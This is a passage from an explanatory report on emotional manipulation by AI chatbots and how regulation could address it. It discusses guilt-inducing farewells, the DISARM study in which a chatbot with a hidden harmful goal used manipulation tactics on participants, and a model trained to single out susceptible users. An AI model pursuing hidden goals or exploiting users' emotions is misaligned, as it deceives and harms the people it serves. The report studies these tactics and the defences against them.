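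The recommendation on goodbyes has the most direct support. Joshi and colleagues say that, by default, chatbots shouldn't respond to a goodbye with simulated distress, guilt-inducing language or hints of neglect. Flourish, the wellness app in the De Freitas study, avoided these tactics in all 200 of its test conversations. The rule is also easy to check, because a regulator can open an account, say goodbye a few hundred times and count the replies that break it.

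But a rule against guilt alone would miss the most effective farewell in that study, which made people curious. A better rule would require the chatbot to let the user go, whatever emotion it might otherwise use to keep them. Joshi and colleagues recommend something close to this elsewhere in their report, that chatbots should let conversations end instead of prolonging them artificially.

### Showing users the manipulation as it happens

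A warning may work better if it identifies what the chatbot is doing at that moment. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested this with 488 American adults. Each asked a chatbot for advice on a topic such as managing money. The chatbot ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, had a hidden, harmful goal, and could use the 17 tactics from the PUPPET study. About half of the participants used an ordinary chat window, and the rest used a display called DISARM.

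After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM interrupted the conversation with a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, it tagged each manipulative reply as emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Participants who opened a tagged reply saw the relevant phrase highlighted, with the name of the tactic, an explanation of how it might affect them, and the hidden goal it might serve. A summary counted the tactics used so far.

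Participants rated their agreement with a statement that the chatbot was secretly promoting, from 0 to 100, before and after the chat:

| Measure | Ordinary chat | With DISARM |
|---|---|---|
| Average move towards the chatbot's goal (points) | 15.3 | 3.3 |
| Average gain in confidence in their own rating (points) | 11.2 | 10.7 |
| "It had good intentions" (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| "Its advice was biased" (1 to 7) | 4.3 | 5.6 |

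DISARM therefore cut the average shift by 78% (12.0 / 15.3), a large effect for a few labels. It worked even though most people never challenged the chatbot's motives. Participants questioned its intentions or told it to stop manipulating them in only 4.6% of their messages, while 40.5% showed no resistance. Participants who more often went along with the chatbot tended to move further towards its goal (correlation 0.28), but people who were easily persuaded may have had less reason to object.

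DISARM displayed the tactic that the chatbot had written down before each reply, so it didn't have to detect tactics itself. This is the main obstacle to using it in practice. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two of them agreed only moderately on 100 replies (a kappa between 0.35 and 0.49, where 0 is chance). A language model barely agreed with either of them (0.01 to 0.11). A company could build such a display into its own product, but a company that profits from manipulation has little reason to. An independent browser extension would have to identify tactics from the text, which neither the researchers nor the language model did reliably.

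The experiment also doesn't show which part of DISARM helped. The opening notice might have been enough, since a person who learns that an adviser could be manipulative will discount the advice. Some participants may have moved less because they didn't want to look gullible. Because everyone talked to a manipulative chatbot, the study can't show how false alarms would affect people. If a tag appeared under an honest warning about eviction, the tenant might ignore the warning.

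Smith and colleagues also did not test whether the effect lasts. People get used to security warnings and stop reading them, and they could start ignoring a tag that appears every day. As a remedy, the researchers propose that the chatbot also drop its hidden goal when a user objects or asks for the other side, so that the user doesn't have to keep resisting it.

### Testing wording, beliefs and long-term effects

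Companies need to test both a system's wording and its effect on people's beliefs, because PUPPET's language detectors barely predicted how far beliefs moved, and an honest argument can also change beliefs. Under the AI Act, wording can help show that a system used a manipulative technique, while changes in beliefs and choices can help show that it distorted people's decisions.

Neither test covers what happens over months. Ifländer and colleagues argue that this gap is the central weakness of current safety testing. They use "affective safety" for the risks that arise because people have emotions, and say that many of the resulting harms build up through replies that each look harmless. Their clearest example is a teenager who died by suicide after a recommendation system had shown them more than 20,000 pieces of self-harm content. Judging each item separately would miss the cumulative effect.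 The researchers add that training on ratings of single replies has the same problem, because raters reward warmth and agreement without seeing the later effects.

The logic is sound, but the size of the problem is unknown, and the paper contains no new measurements. Small effects don't always add up to a large one. If a guilt-laden farewell kept a user 26 seconds longer every night for a year, the total would be about 2.6 hours, which is annoying but hardly a serious harm. For the damage to be greater, the pleas would have to change the user, for example by making them feel responsible for the companion and reluctant to see friends. This is plausible, but showing it would require following users over time.

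Some of the proposed harms are also hard to test. Ifländer and colleagues describe "affective self-alienation", in which a system gradually reshapes someone's feelings until they no longer reflect the person's own values. The person may not notice, because the new feelings seem authentic, so asking users may not reveal the harm. Researchers also need a way to distinguish it from ordinary changes in people's feelings. Comparing users randomly assigned to different versions of a chatbot would help, as would asking their friends and partners.

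The paper makes a stronger point when it criticises the AI Act for mentioning emotions explicitly only in connection with biometric data. Even so, the Act's ban on manipulation can cover emotional tactics without naming them, and its preamble recognises accumulated harm. The kind of evidence Ifländer and colleagues want would be relevant under the Act, but hardly anyone has collected it.

### Should the law ban inferring distress?

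Banning systems from inferring emotions from typed text would be the simplest way to close the gap, but it would also prevent chatbots from responding to distress. A chatbot would have to answer "How many of these pills are safe to take at once?" in the same way for a worried parent and for someone who has just written that nobody would miss them.

Such a ban would also clash with existing law. New York requires companion chatbots to try to detect suicidal thoughts, which usually means inferring them from what a user types. The AI Act bans emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical and safety reasons. The same exception in a general ban wouldn't cover smaller kindnesses. If an assistant couldn't infer that a tenant was embarrassed about the rent, it would have no reason to ask "What could you pay this week?" instead of "Why did you lend out your rent money?"

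A ban on modelling users' emotions might be impossible to apply. Anthropic's interpretability research suggests that models track feelings as part of predicting text, so a developer can't easily switch that tracking off. A ban might also fail to prevent exploitation, since the model that Williams and colleagues trained could identify susceptible users from their favourite colour alone.

It makes more sense to restrict what a system does with its inferences about a user's emotions. The law could let an assistant use signs of distress to soften its wording, suggest a helpline or slow down a purchase, but forbid using them to set a price, time a sales pitch, choose an advertisement or keep someone talking. A regulator could test compliance by sending a lender's chatbot the same loan enquiry many times, half worded as if from a calm tenant and half as if from an ashamed one. The chatbot may reply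 more gently to the ashamed tenant, but it shouldn't push the loan harder or offer worse terms.
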